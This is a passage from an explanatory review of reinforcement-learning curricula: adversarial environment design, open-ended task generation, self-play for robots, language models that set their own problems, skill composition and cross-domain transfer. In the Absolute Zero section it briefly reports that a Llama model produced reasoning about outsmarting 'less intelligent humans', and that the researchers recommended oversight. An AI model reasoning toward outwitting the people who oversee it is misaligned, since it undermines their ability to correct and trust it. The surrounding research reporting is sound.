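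| Maze | Protagonist succeeds | Antagonist succeeds | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Goal walled off | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Once the protagonist can navigate winding corridors, the adversary no longer gets any reward for generating them and has to find something harder. Dennis and colleagues also proved that a learner that minimises its worst-case regret will succeed on every solvable task, provided that a learner capable of this exists and that the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated. The theorem assumes exact regret and a perfect solution, both of which PAIRED only approximates.

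Estimated regret can be too low or too high. If a maze is solvable but neither learner can solve it, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze, even though the protagonist has something to learn there. To reduce noise, PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. If both learners have a 30% chance of success and make four attempts each, the antagonist succeeds at least once 76% of the time, so the estimated regret averages 46 percentage points even though the learners are equally able. More training doesn't close this gap when success depends on luck.

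Learners trained with PAIRED did better on new mazes than those trained with random settings or an ordinary adversary. In 2021, Jiang, Dennis and others reported that a refined version of level replay, which selects from randomly generated mazes, did better still on mazes neither method had used in training. Selecting good levels from a large random supply can therefore work better than training a network to design them.

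### Open-ended task generation

Some researchers have tried to generate new tasks indefinitely, without aiming at any particular one. In 2019, Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber introduced POET, which trained simulated two-legged walkers, each on its own obstacle course. POET created new courses by randomly changing existing ones. It kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers and favoured those that differed most from earlier courses. It also regularly tested whether a walker from one course could do better on another than that course's own walker.

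These exchanges between courses were important because a walker sometimes learned a useful way of moving on a course that seemed to have little to do with its eventual one. POET produced walkers for courses that the same learning algorithm could not solve either from scratch or by gradually making an easy course more like the target. But the researchers tested walkers mainly on courses that POET had generated, and Dennis and colleagues criticised the computation it used to test and discard courses.

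DeepMind's XLand project (2021) put more emphasis on unseen tasks. Its agents trained in about 4,000 simulated three-dimensional worlds on 700,000 games, with goals such as standing near a purple cube or keeping an opponent away from it. A filter selected tasks of suitable difficulty for each agent. The agents then scored at least some reward on almost all of the held-out generated tasks that were possible, though an agent could do this without playing well. They also made progress in hand-designed games such as hide and seek.

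A successor called AdA (2023) could improve at a new task over several attempts without any change to its weights, because it kept a memory of earlier attempts and used it to choose better actions. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it adapted about as quickly as human players. DeepMind tested two automatic curricula for choosing training tasks, one that filtered tasks by difficulty and one based on level replay. Both gave better results on unseen tasks than uniform sampling.

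### From simulation to robots

Robots trained in simulation must eventually perform the task in the real world, where friction, weight and timing never quite match the simulated values. Developers often vary these properties at random during training so that the robot learns to handle a range of values. A skill learned over too narrow a range may fail on a real robot, but the learner may never succeed if the range is too wide at the start.

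In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube by varying physical properties, such as the size of the cube or the friction of the fingers, over a widening range. Each property began at a single value. The system regularly tested the learner at the edge of the current range, then widened the range if the learner performed well and narrowed it if the learner performed badly. This is a curriculum based on success rates, applied to physical conditions instead of separate problems.

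The hand never trained on a real cube. In ten trials with a thoroughly scrambled real cube, it solved the cube twice and got at least halfway six times. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the network had to learn only the physical manipulation. The best network trained with widening ranges averaged about 27 of the 43 required manipulations, compared with fewer than 2 for a network trained with hand-chosen ranges, but the best network had also trained for longer. The hand could still make progress under conditions missing from the simulation, such as wearing a rubber glove or having two fingers tied together.

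### Opponents as a curriculum

In a competitive game, the opponent determines how hard the task is. In self-play, a learner plays against copies of itself and so wins about half its games, the win rate at which a win-or-lose reward has the highest variance. Its opponents improve as it does, so no one has to design harder tasks. DeepMind used self-play to train AlphaGo Zero, which beat an earlier champion program at Go by 100 games to 0 after three days of training.

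Self-play prepares a learner only for the kinds of opponents it produces. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues first reported training opponents to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play that plays far better than any human. These opponents eventually won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Their strategies would have failed against ordinary strong players, which suggests that KataGo had seldom needed to learn a defence against them.

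Robots can learn through self-play after a curriculum of simpler skills. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) first trained small simulated humanoid robots to get up from the ground and to score goals. They then combined the two skills and trained the robots in one-on-one soccer against earlier copies of themselves. Real robots walked 181% faster with the learned controller than with a hand-programmed one, and took 63% less time to get up after a fall.

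The robotics company Skild AI claims to have applied self-play to a much more general robot model. According to its announcement, *Physical Self-Play* (2026), its S1 model played soccer against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years, with scoring as its only objective. The company reports that the model learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle, and could then play on a real humanoid. The announcement includes videos but no success rates or comparison with another training method.

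Goals were the only reward during self-play, but earlier training used other rewards. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the model first practised dribbling and kicking in separate drills, each with its own reward and a human example to follow. It also started from a model pretrained partly on human videos. The company says the player could barely walk in its first simulated months, which is hard to reconcile with it having already practised dribbling, unless the 140 years include the drills.

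Humanoids Daily also notes that Skild has not published the training time, the computation used or the details of the transfer to a real robot. The 140 years are the total amount of simulated practice, not how long training took. Running 10,000 simulated matches at once at normal speed would produce 140 years of practice in about five days. OpenAI reported a total of about 13,000 simulated years for its Rubik's cube work.

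In a separate soccer study in *Science Robotics*, researchers trained a humanoid robot's controller entirely in simulation and used it on real robots with no further training. A press release from the robot's manufacturer, Booster Robotics (2026), reports a success rate of about 90% for kicks from frontfield positions. This result supports transfer from simulation for one skill, but it doesn't show whether self-play would have helped.

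### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can propose tasks in ordinary words, which can describe far more tasks than a fixed set of maze walls or physical properties can. In *Game On*, an early example for robots, Zhang, Lampe and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, a picture of a simulated robot's workspace and a list of the robot's past successes and failures. Gemini proposed a new task, broke it into steps and matched each step to a skill the robot already had. The robot then attempted the sequence, and the resulting data helped train its controller.

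If any step had no matching skill, the system discarded the plan. The missing skill might have been a good one for the robot to learn next, but the researchers had no reliable way to produce a reward for an arbitrary new skill.

Computer programs avoid this problem because running one shows what it does. In May 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, in which one language model both sets and solves programming puzzles:

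1. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input.
2. A computer runs the program, rejects it if it crashes or gives inconsistent results, and records the output.
3. As solver, the model gets part of this information and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The computer checks the answer, and RL updates the model in both roles.

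If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward is 1 − s. The exceptions are problems the solver always solves, which are trivial, and problems it never solves, which seem impossible. The reward for both is zero. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained an average of 5.0 points on programming tests and 15.2 points on mathematics tests, although the training loop used no mathematics problems. Training began from a single trivial program, but the model had already learned from a huge amount of human-written code in pretraining. One Llama model in the project produced reasoning about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", so the team recommended oversight of such loops even when no person writes the problems.

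R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced three months later, extended the idea to mathematics problems without a program to check the answers. It starts with two copies of the same model, a challenger and a solver. The solver answers each of the challenger's questions ten times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. If s is the share of answers that match this key, the main part of the challenger's reward is

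1 − 2 · |s − 0.5|.

The challenger's reward is highest when half the answers match. A further penalty discourages the challenger from repeating similar questions, and the solver trains only on questions for which the share of matching answers is neither very high nor very low.

After three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters had improved from about 42.6 to 49.1 on a set of mathematics tests. Over the same rounds, the accuracy of the answer keys fell from 79% to 63%, as judged by a stronger model, because the solver's most common answer was more often wrong as the questions got harder.

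This decline follows partly from the challenger's reward. Suppose five of the solver's ten answers to a question are 12, three are 15 and two are something else. The question earns the maximum reward, and 12 becomes the answer key. If the correct answer is 15, RL will make the solver less likely to give it. An ambiguous question can also divide the solver's answers evenly, and it then earns the same reward as a hard one. The variance argument favours problems the model solves about half the time, but when the model also supplies the answer key, disagreement among its answers makes the key less reliable.

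Gains on tests don't prove that a model learned new skills from the generated problems. Absolute Zero and R-Zero mainly used Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained one Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 with rewards for correct answers. Other model families did not show the same effect. RL may therefore improve a Qwen model partly by bringing out methods it learned in pretraining, whatever the quality of the problems.

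Later systems tie the generated problems to something outside the loop. In December 2025 Wenhao Yu and colleagues reported that unguided loops often plateau quickly or even get worse, as problems drift away from the intended subject or become too similar. To counter this, they showed the challenger a few human-written examples. The same month, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta described a model that inserts bugs into real software and then learns to repair them, judged by how the software behaves in tests. It gained 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair written independently of the loop.

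In January 2026 Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues changed the teacher's reward to depend on whether its problems helped the student. They collected mathematics problems that a model had failed in all of 128 attempts, so ordinary RL had almost no successes to learn from. A teacher copy of the model, which never saw these problems, wrote easier ones for a student copy to train on. The teacher earned a reward only if the student then improved on some of the hard problems.

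This worked better than rewarding the teacher for problems of a suitable difficulty, and it avoided the loss of variety that often affects other loops. The practice problems didn't always need correct answers. Clear wording and a sensible structure mattered more to the student's progress, perhaps because even a flawed solution could exercise a useful method. Testing the teacher this way takes a lot of computation, since each set of practice problems requires a training run for the student.

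## How earlier skills combine into new ones

A model that improves under reinforcement learning (RL) may have gained a new ability, or it may only be using an old one more reliably. If RL only makes existing abilities more frequent, pretraining limits how many tasks a system can perform. But if RL can also combine simple skills into new ones, a model that starts with a modest number of skills could learn to perform a much wider range of tasks.

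### New abilities or more frequent ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the main case for the more pessimistic view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

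A made-up case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a set. RL raises the chance to 80% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

A base model with hundreds of attempts will guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school word problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model and the RL model had each answered 25 of these, with sound reasoning at least once for 24 and 23 respectively. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the kinds of solutions the RL models gave, whereas distillation from a stronger model could add new patterns of reasoning.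 They limited these conclusions to current RL methods and suggested that longer training, or practice on tasks with many steps, might do more.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tried longer training in ProRL, published in May 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model beat its base model across a wide range of k, the number of attempts sampled per problem, and solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. Coverage, the share of problems a model can solve at least once, grew most where the base model had been weak. On some mathematics benchmarks where it was already strong, coverage stayed the same or shrank, much as Yue's team had found. The two results therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The next section covers a strategy-selection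 theory from October 2026 that also deals with changes in coverage.

Pass@k can't fully settle the dispute. A language model gives some probability to almost any sequence of tokens, so a solution that never appears in 1,000 attempts may just be very rare. Small values of k are even less informative. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that RL models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were still clearly ahead of their base models at 16 attempts, and interprets this as a sign of new reasoning patterns. But many of the crossings Yue and colleagues observed came at larger values of k. Experiments that control what a model has learned before RL give clearer evidence.

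### A worked example with two functions

Let f reverse a word and let g copy a word's first letter to the end. Then f(cat) is "tac", g(cat) is "catc", and g(f(cat)) is "tact".

| Training on | Example | What the model can learn | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| f alone | cat → tac | How to reverse a word | g, and how to pass a result to another function |
| g alone | cat → catc | How to copy the first letter to the end | f, and how to pass a result to another function |
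| g(f(x)) | cat → tac → tact | Both operations and the hand-off between them | The ability to use f or g in other combinations |

In the last row, a model that imitates only examples of g(f(x)) could learn a single rule instead of learning to combine f and g, such as "write the word backwards, then add the original word's last letter". This rule correctly answers every training question but doesn't help with g(x) or f(g(x)).

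Suppose that a model has learned f and g separately and performs each correctly 90% of the time. Given g(f(x)), it passes f's result to g only 5% of the time, and otherwise it applies g to the original word. About 4% of its attempts succeed (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). If attempts are sampled in groups of 16, 48% of groups contain at least one success, which RL can reinforce. Every successful attempt passes f's result to g, so the model learns to do this more often. If the model had never learned g properly and got it right only 1% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups would contain a success.

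By the pass@k test, RL has only amplified an existing ability, since the model could already solve g(f(x)) occasionally. But the same change can have a much larger effect on longer chains. With five functions and four hand-offs, the model succeeds about once in 270,000 attempts when each hand-off happens 5% of the time. If RL raises that rate to 95% for every pair of functions, the model succeeds 48% of the time. Making one step more frequent can therefore give the model an ability it practically lacked, if the step transfers to combinations the model has not practised.

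### Learning the separate skills first

An atomic skill is a single operation, like f or g, that larger tasks combine with others. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (December 2025), Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested whether a model needs such skills before RL can combine them. They wrote biographies of invented people so that no model could have seen the facts in pretraining. The two atomic skills were recalling facts from training and using new facts in the prompt, and combined questions required both. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new editor, and the model would have to recall who her business partner was and what he did for a living.

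The main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on combined questions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but before RL. A chain is the series of relations that a question follows, such as editor, then business partner, then occupation.

| SFT on | Familiar chains | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
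| The two atomic skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Training the model to imitate combined questions worked very well, but its score fell to 18.4% when questions used a relation that was absent from its training questions. An appendix gives 7.8% for what seems to be the same measurement, which would make the drop larger. Learning the atomic skills separately did not make the model good at combining them either.

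After RL on combined questions, the model that had learned the atomic skills nearly doubled its accuracy on all three kinds of question, while the model that had imitated combined questions gained almost nothing. This could have been partly because the second model had less room to improve, since it started at 90% on familiar chains. To check, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned other models on only 10% or 20% of the combined questions, so that they started RL at about the same level as the model with the atomic skills. These models also gained very little. Models that had learned only one of the two skills gained more, but still generalised poorly.

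The pass@k curves differed in the same way. After training on both atomic skills, the RL model kept a clear lead over its starting model at 512 attempts, but after training on combined questions, the lead disappeared by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL can create new skills in the first case and only amplifies existing ones in the second. A lead at 512 attempts shows only that the starting model rarely produced correct solutions, not that it couldn't, but the contrast between the two models holds either way.

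RL also delayed the first error in a chain. Before RL, the model with the atomic skills typically made this error 18.5% of the way through, usually when it needed a fact from the prompt. After RL, the error came 71.8% of the way through, usually when the model had to recall a fact from training. RL had apparently made the model better at switching between the two sources, leaving recall as its main weakness.

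### Practising skills in combination

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, asked what the RL problems need to contain. Their tasks closely resemble the example with f and g. They used 24 functions that transform strings of letters and 10 routing patterns that determine which earlier results each step receives. In most experiments, the model first imitated correct solutions to three-step problems, then practised with RL.

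On new four-step problems, the fine-tuned model scored 4.8%. RL on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while RL on three-step problems raised it to 42.6% with the same number of training steps. The model trained on three-step problems also got better at single functions, although it had never practised one alone.

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues removed eight of the functions from the RL problems, together with every combination that used them. Although SFT had already covered these functions, the model's accuracy on problems that used them fell. Putting the functions back inside combinations recovered most of the lost accuracy, but putting them back as isolated exercises did not generalise well to deeper combinations. The results were similar for routing patterns, which simpler combinations restored better than deeper ones did.

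This only seems to contradict the December finding that isolated atomic skills were the best preparation, because the two experiments changed different stages of training. Cheng's models learned the skills separately during SFT and then practised combining them during RL. In Kong's experiment, isolated exercises replaced the combined practice in RL, so the model was not rewarded for passing results into or out of the restored functions. Both findings imply that a model needs to learn the atomic skills before RL and practise combining them during RL.

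A formula from Kong and colleagues makes the point more exact. Let p be the share of attempts that include a particular step, and let Δ be the success rate with that step minus the success rate without it. The training signal in favour of the step is proportional to

p · (1 − p) · Δ.

In the example with f and g, 5% of attempts include the hand-off (p = 0.05) and Δ = 0.81, so the signal is about 0.038. If the model gets g right only 1% of the time, Δ falls to 0.009 and the signal becomes 90 times weaker. This case corresponds to the missing atomic skill in the December study. If the model practises only f(x) and g(x), no attempt includes a hand-off, so p is zero and RL can't reinforce the hand-off, however well the model performs each function.

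Kong and colleagues also confirmed that leaving skills out of SFT limits what RL can achieve later. When SFT left out four of the functions, accuracy on new three-step combinations after RL was 36%, compared with 55% when SFT covered them all. On familiar combinations, the two models scored 96% and 98%, so a test of only those combinations would have shown little of this gap.

Kong's models generalised better after imitating combined solutions than after imitating single functions, whereas Cheng's did better after learning the skills separately. Overlap between the SFT and RL problems may explain this difference. Kong found that RL helped least when SFT had already covered all the combinations in the RL problems, and most when the two sets had no combinations in common. Cheng's combined questions came from the same pool in both stages, so RL may have added little. No experiment has tested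 this explanation across both kinds of task, and both studies used artificial data.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on four older tests of whether a model can recombine familiar parts. In one of these, SCAN, a model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into actions, here JUMP JUMP LTURN. In the hardest version, the model trains on short sequences and is tested on longer ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 11.9% on this version after SFT. RL that rewarded only fully correct answers raised the score to 18.5%, and RL with extra credit for correct parts and structure raised it to 23.4%.

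RL beat SFT in every comparison at one attempt, but the lead nearly vanished at ten. In a separate set of samples on the same SCAN test, the results were:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| RL, correct answers only | 18.6% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| RL, credit for parts and structure | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

This looks like amplification. The fine-tuned model could already produce many of the right answers, but it often produced sequences common in its training data instead. Fu and Liu found more of these sequences in its wrong answers than in the RL models' wrong answers. The result also fits the December study. The RL models had begun with SFT on the combined task itself, and in that condition Cheng's RL model also lost its lead as the number of attempts grew.

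### Chaining ordinary problems together

Composition can also make problems that have become too easy for RL useful again. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, found that one model came to solve about 75% of a set of 12,000 mathematics problems on every sampled attempt. They proposed joining easy problems into harder ones:

1. Take a problem with a numerical answer and call the answer X. In their example, X is the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7.
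2. Take another problem and replace one of its numbers with Y. In the example, the number was 1.
3. Add a sentence that connects them, such as "Y is 6 less than X".

The model must now solve the first problem to find out what the second one is. The answer to the second problem is unchanged, so a program can still check it. If a model solves each problem 90% of the time, it should solve the pair about 81% of the time, which brings back some of the training signal.

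Xu and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model on the original problems and another on two-part problems, then tested both on three-part problems. The first scored 40.27% and the second 69.39%. Bigger models gained less, though at 14 billion parameters the score still rose from 70.09% to 80.35%. Neither model had practised on three-part problems, so the skill of connecting problems carried over to longer chains.

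Scores on ordinary tests also improved. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems rose from 16.6% to 20.2%. Training on single problems, then pairs, then triples raised it to 26.3%, although this curriculum also involved more training. Starting with triples was slightly worse than training on pairs, so longer chains were useful mainly as a later stage.

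Two controls suggest that the connection between the problems mattered. Placing two problems side by side without connecting them lowered the model's overall score from 28.1% to 24.8%, while the same number of connected pairs raised it to 30.3%. Giving the model the intermediate value removed the benefit, leaving the score at 28.0%.

Xu and colleagues also examined 40 cases in which a model could solve both problems alone but not together. In 22 of them, it failed to connect the problems correctly, for instance by carrying the wrong value forward. After training on connected problems, there were only 7 such failures. These failures resemble the example with f and g, where the model has both skills but fails to combine them.

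The method also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@32 on AIME 2024, from 56.7% with ordinary RL to 66.7%. This doesn't directly answer Yue's argument, because the comparison isn't with the base model. The test also has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three of them.

### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, looked for skills that recombine across subjects. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned some mathematics, then trained it only on four kinds of logic puzzle, including Bridges, in which the player connects islands according to numerical clues. Solving these puzzles, like doing mathematics, involves trying an idea, working out its consequences, checking them and sometimes starting again.

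The researchers first fine-tuned the model to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by a stronger DeepSeek model, then trained two versions of it with RL. One version earned rewards only for solving puzzles. The other also earned a novelty bonus for correct solutions that contained steps the fine-tuned model would rarely have produced. The table shows the results on 100 very hard mathematics problems.

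| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7% | 23.0% |
| After ordinary RL on puzzles | 2.8% | 29.0% |
| After RL with the novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% |

To find out what had transferred, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label passages of the model's reasoning as one of nine kinds of step, including planning, computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. The original model's solutions to the mathematics problems contained an average of 2.8 labelled passages. After SFT on puzzles, they contained 19.6, including about four checks and two hypotheses. The puzzle training data included no mathematics problems, so the model had carried over a way of reasoning from the puzzles.

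Ordinary RL mostly rearranged these steps. Computing passages rose from 4.6 to 8.1 per solution, and the longest unbroken run of alternating computing and checking roughly doubled, from an average of 3.2 passages to 6.6. Hypotheses became 70% less common and backtracking 80% less common. On the training puzzles, the model increasingly found a good approach at once and had little reason to reconsider. Rarely reconsidering works poorly on harder mathematics problems, where a promising approach often fails.

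The novelty bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and brought back some of the hypotheses. The researchers think this explains why the version with the bonus solved more problems, but the evidence is weak. That version solved 16 problems that the ordinary RL version did not, and failed on 9 that the ordinary version solved, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Only 3 of the 24 successful attempts on those 16 problems contained one of the recovery patterns the researchers had identified, though this was still a higher rate than in the failed attempts, where 8 of 488 did.

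The overall rise from 16% to 36% is harder to attribute to chance. But 7 of those 20 points came from imitating a stronger model, not from RL, and Yue and colleagues had already identified imitation as a way to widen what a model can do. The trained models also wrote much longer solutions, so 32 attempts gave them far more room to reason than the original model had used. And the curves may still cross after more than 32 attempts. Maniparambil and colleagues tested only one model and one family of RL algorithms. Their results are therefore good evidence that general steps such as checking can transfer from puzzles to mathematics, but weaker evidence that RL created abilities the original model could never have shown.

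## What training in one domain does to ability in others

Training a model on mathematics problems changes parameters that it also uses for code, conversation and everything else. These changes cause both gains and losses outside the training domain, and one training run usually produces both. Most of the recent evidence comes from experiments in which researchers use reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model on reasoning problems in one domain, then test it on others.

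### Which domains gain

Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, and on all six sets together, 18,000 problems in total.

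Training on other domains often raised scores in mathematics, code and science, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the model trained on those domains directly. Within a domain, outside training helped most on the easier tests. For example, it helped much more on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, than on the harder AIME 2024. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had learned a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any further training could bring it out. They did not vary the pretraining data, so this remains a hypothesis.

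Training on the mixture of all six domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixture included the same 3,000 problems per domain as the single-domain runs, so adding the other domains did not noticeably hurt performance, although the mixed run was longer.

Training only on harder mathematics problems improved a model's performance in mathematics but hurt it on some easier tasks in other domains. The team compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all their mathematics problems with one trained only on the harder ones. The harder set raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of short programs, from 82.3% to 73.1%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance could explain part of the difference. But accuracy also collapsed after about 100 training steps, so chance is less likely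 to explain all of it.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern in a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
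| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics. Most of the gain from training on mathematics therefore can't have come from learning more mathematics. Some of it may have come from general habits such as checking, which also transferred from puzzles to mathematics in Maniparambil and colleagues' experiments. Some may have come from learning to put the final answer in the form the grader requires.

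The science scores make the second explanation hard to dismiss. GPQA, the science test, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The untrained model scored between 8% and 11%, which suggests that many of its answers were not in a usable form. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing. The science training problems were all multiple-choice, so a model trained on them learned the answer format along with the subject.

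*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the library's games raised its accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithmic problems raised accuracy in algebra by 29.1 percentage points and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%.

In a separate experiment, training the same model on some games raised its score on a game it hadn't practised from 0% to only 3.3%. Training on either algebra or games also lowered its score on a set of visual pattern puzzles by about 2 points. The reward included a small bonus for correct formatting, so formatting may have contributed to the gains here too.

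The size of the gain also depended on the base model. After training on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, a separate set of competition problems, while a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1 points.

### Measuring transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published models that had received extra training in reasoning. For each test they calculated the relative gain over the model's own base model:

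gain = (new score − base score) / base score.

They then averaged the gains within three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The Transferability Index is the average gain outside mathematics divided by the average gain in mathematics, times 100. If a model improves from 40% to 60% in mathematics (a gain of 50%) and from 50% to 55% elsewhere (a gain of 10%), its index is 20. A negative index means that the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks.

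In the team's main comparison, all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had negative indices on the tasks that need little reasoning, from −3 to −166. Four of the five RL models had positive indices, and the fifth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had −7. These models differed in many other ways, so the team also trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, separately with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT examples were correct solutions by a larger Qwen model. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

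| Kind of test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The scores are more informative than the index, which can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. Another SFT model in the experiment had an index of 741.5 on other reasoning, against 79.6 for the RL model, even though it scored lower on three of the four tests. It had improved much less at mathematics, which made its gains elsewhere look larger. A low base score also inflates the index. On ACPBench, a planning test, the base model scored only 10.7%, so a rise to 69.3% counted as a gain of nearly 550% and dominated the average.

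### The same data in two models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Ziheng Cheng, Yixiao Huang and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with a second model family. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics problems from the same collection. RL improved most of the mathematics scores, but on 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics it raised one model's score and lowered the other's. The table shows five of these tests, and two on which both models' scores moved in the same direction.

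| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Tool use | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 78.6% |
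| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

RL lowered 6 of Qwen's 14 scores outside the training domain and 10 of Gemma's. SFT lowered 10 of Qwen's and all 14 of Gemma's. The example solutions used for SFT came from another Qwen model, which may be why imitating them did less damage to Qwen.

The models differed in prior training as well as family, since the Qwen model had only been pretrained, while the Gemma model had already been tuned to follow instructions. Their final planning scores were almost the same, so Qwen may have gained something that Gemma already had. Gemma also learned much less from the mathematics problems, improving from 25.9% to 28.4% on AIME 2024 while Qwen improved from 14.3% to 33.1%. The comparison shows that transfer depends on the model, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

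The two projects got different results even with the same base model and similar data. RL slightly improved Qwen's instruction following in the 2025 experiment but lowered it by 6.6 points in the 2026 one. On AIME 2024, RL scored 3.7 points higher than SFT in the 2025 experiment and 29.9 points lower in the 2026 one. Even before RL or SFT, the model scored 10.7% on planning in one project and 54.3% in the other. That gap must come from the testing procedure, so small cross-domain effects are hard to trust unless one team measured both sides of the comparison.

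Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its scores to 30.2% on CodeContests and 46.2% on the math benchmark AIME 2024. Its scores on tool use and instruction following fell a little further.

### A theory of strategy selection

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with a model of reasoning in two stages. The language model picks a strategy z for problem x, then uses it to produce an answer y:

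P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z).

RL on mathematics makes a model more likely to use strategies that work on mathematics problems. The more similarly the model represents another task, the more this change carries over to it. Whether this helps depends on which strategies the other task needs.

Suppose that, before training, the model chooses strategy A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. A and B work on the training problems, but C doesn't. In the theory's long-run limit, RL removes C and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged, so the probability of A rises to 2/3 and that of B to 1/3. If the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rates on three other tasks change as follows.

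| Strategy the task needs | Before training | After RL | After SFT on examples of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 |
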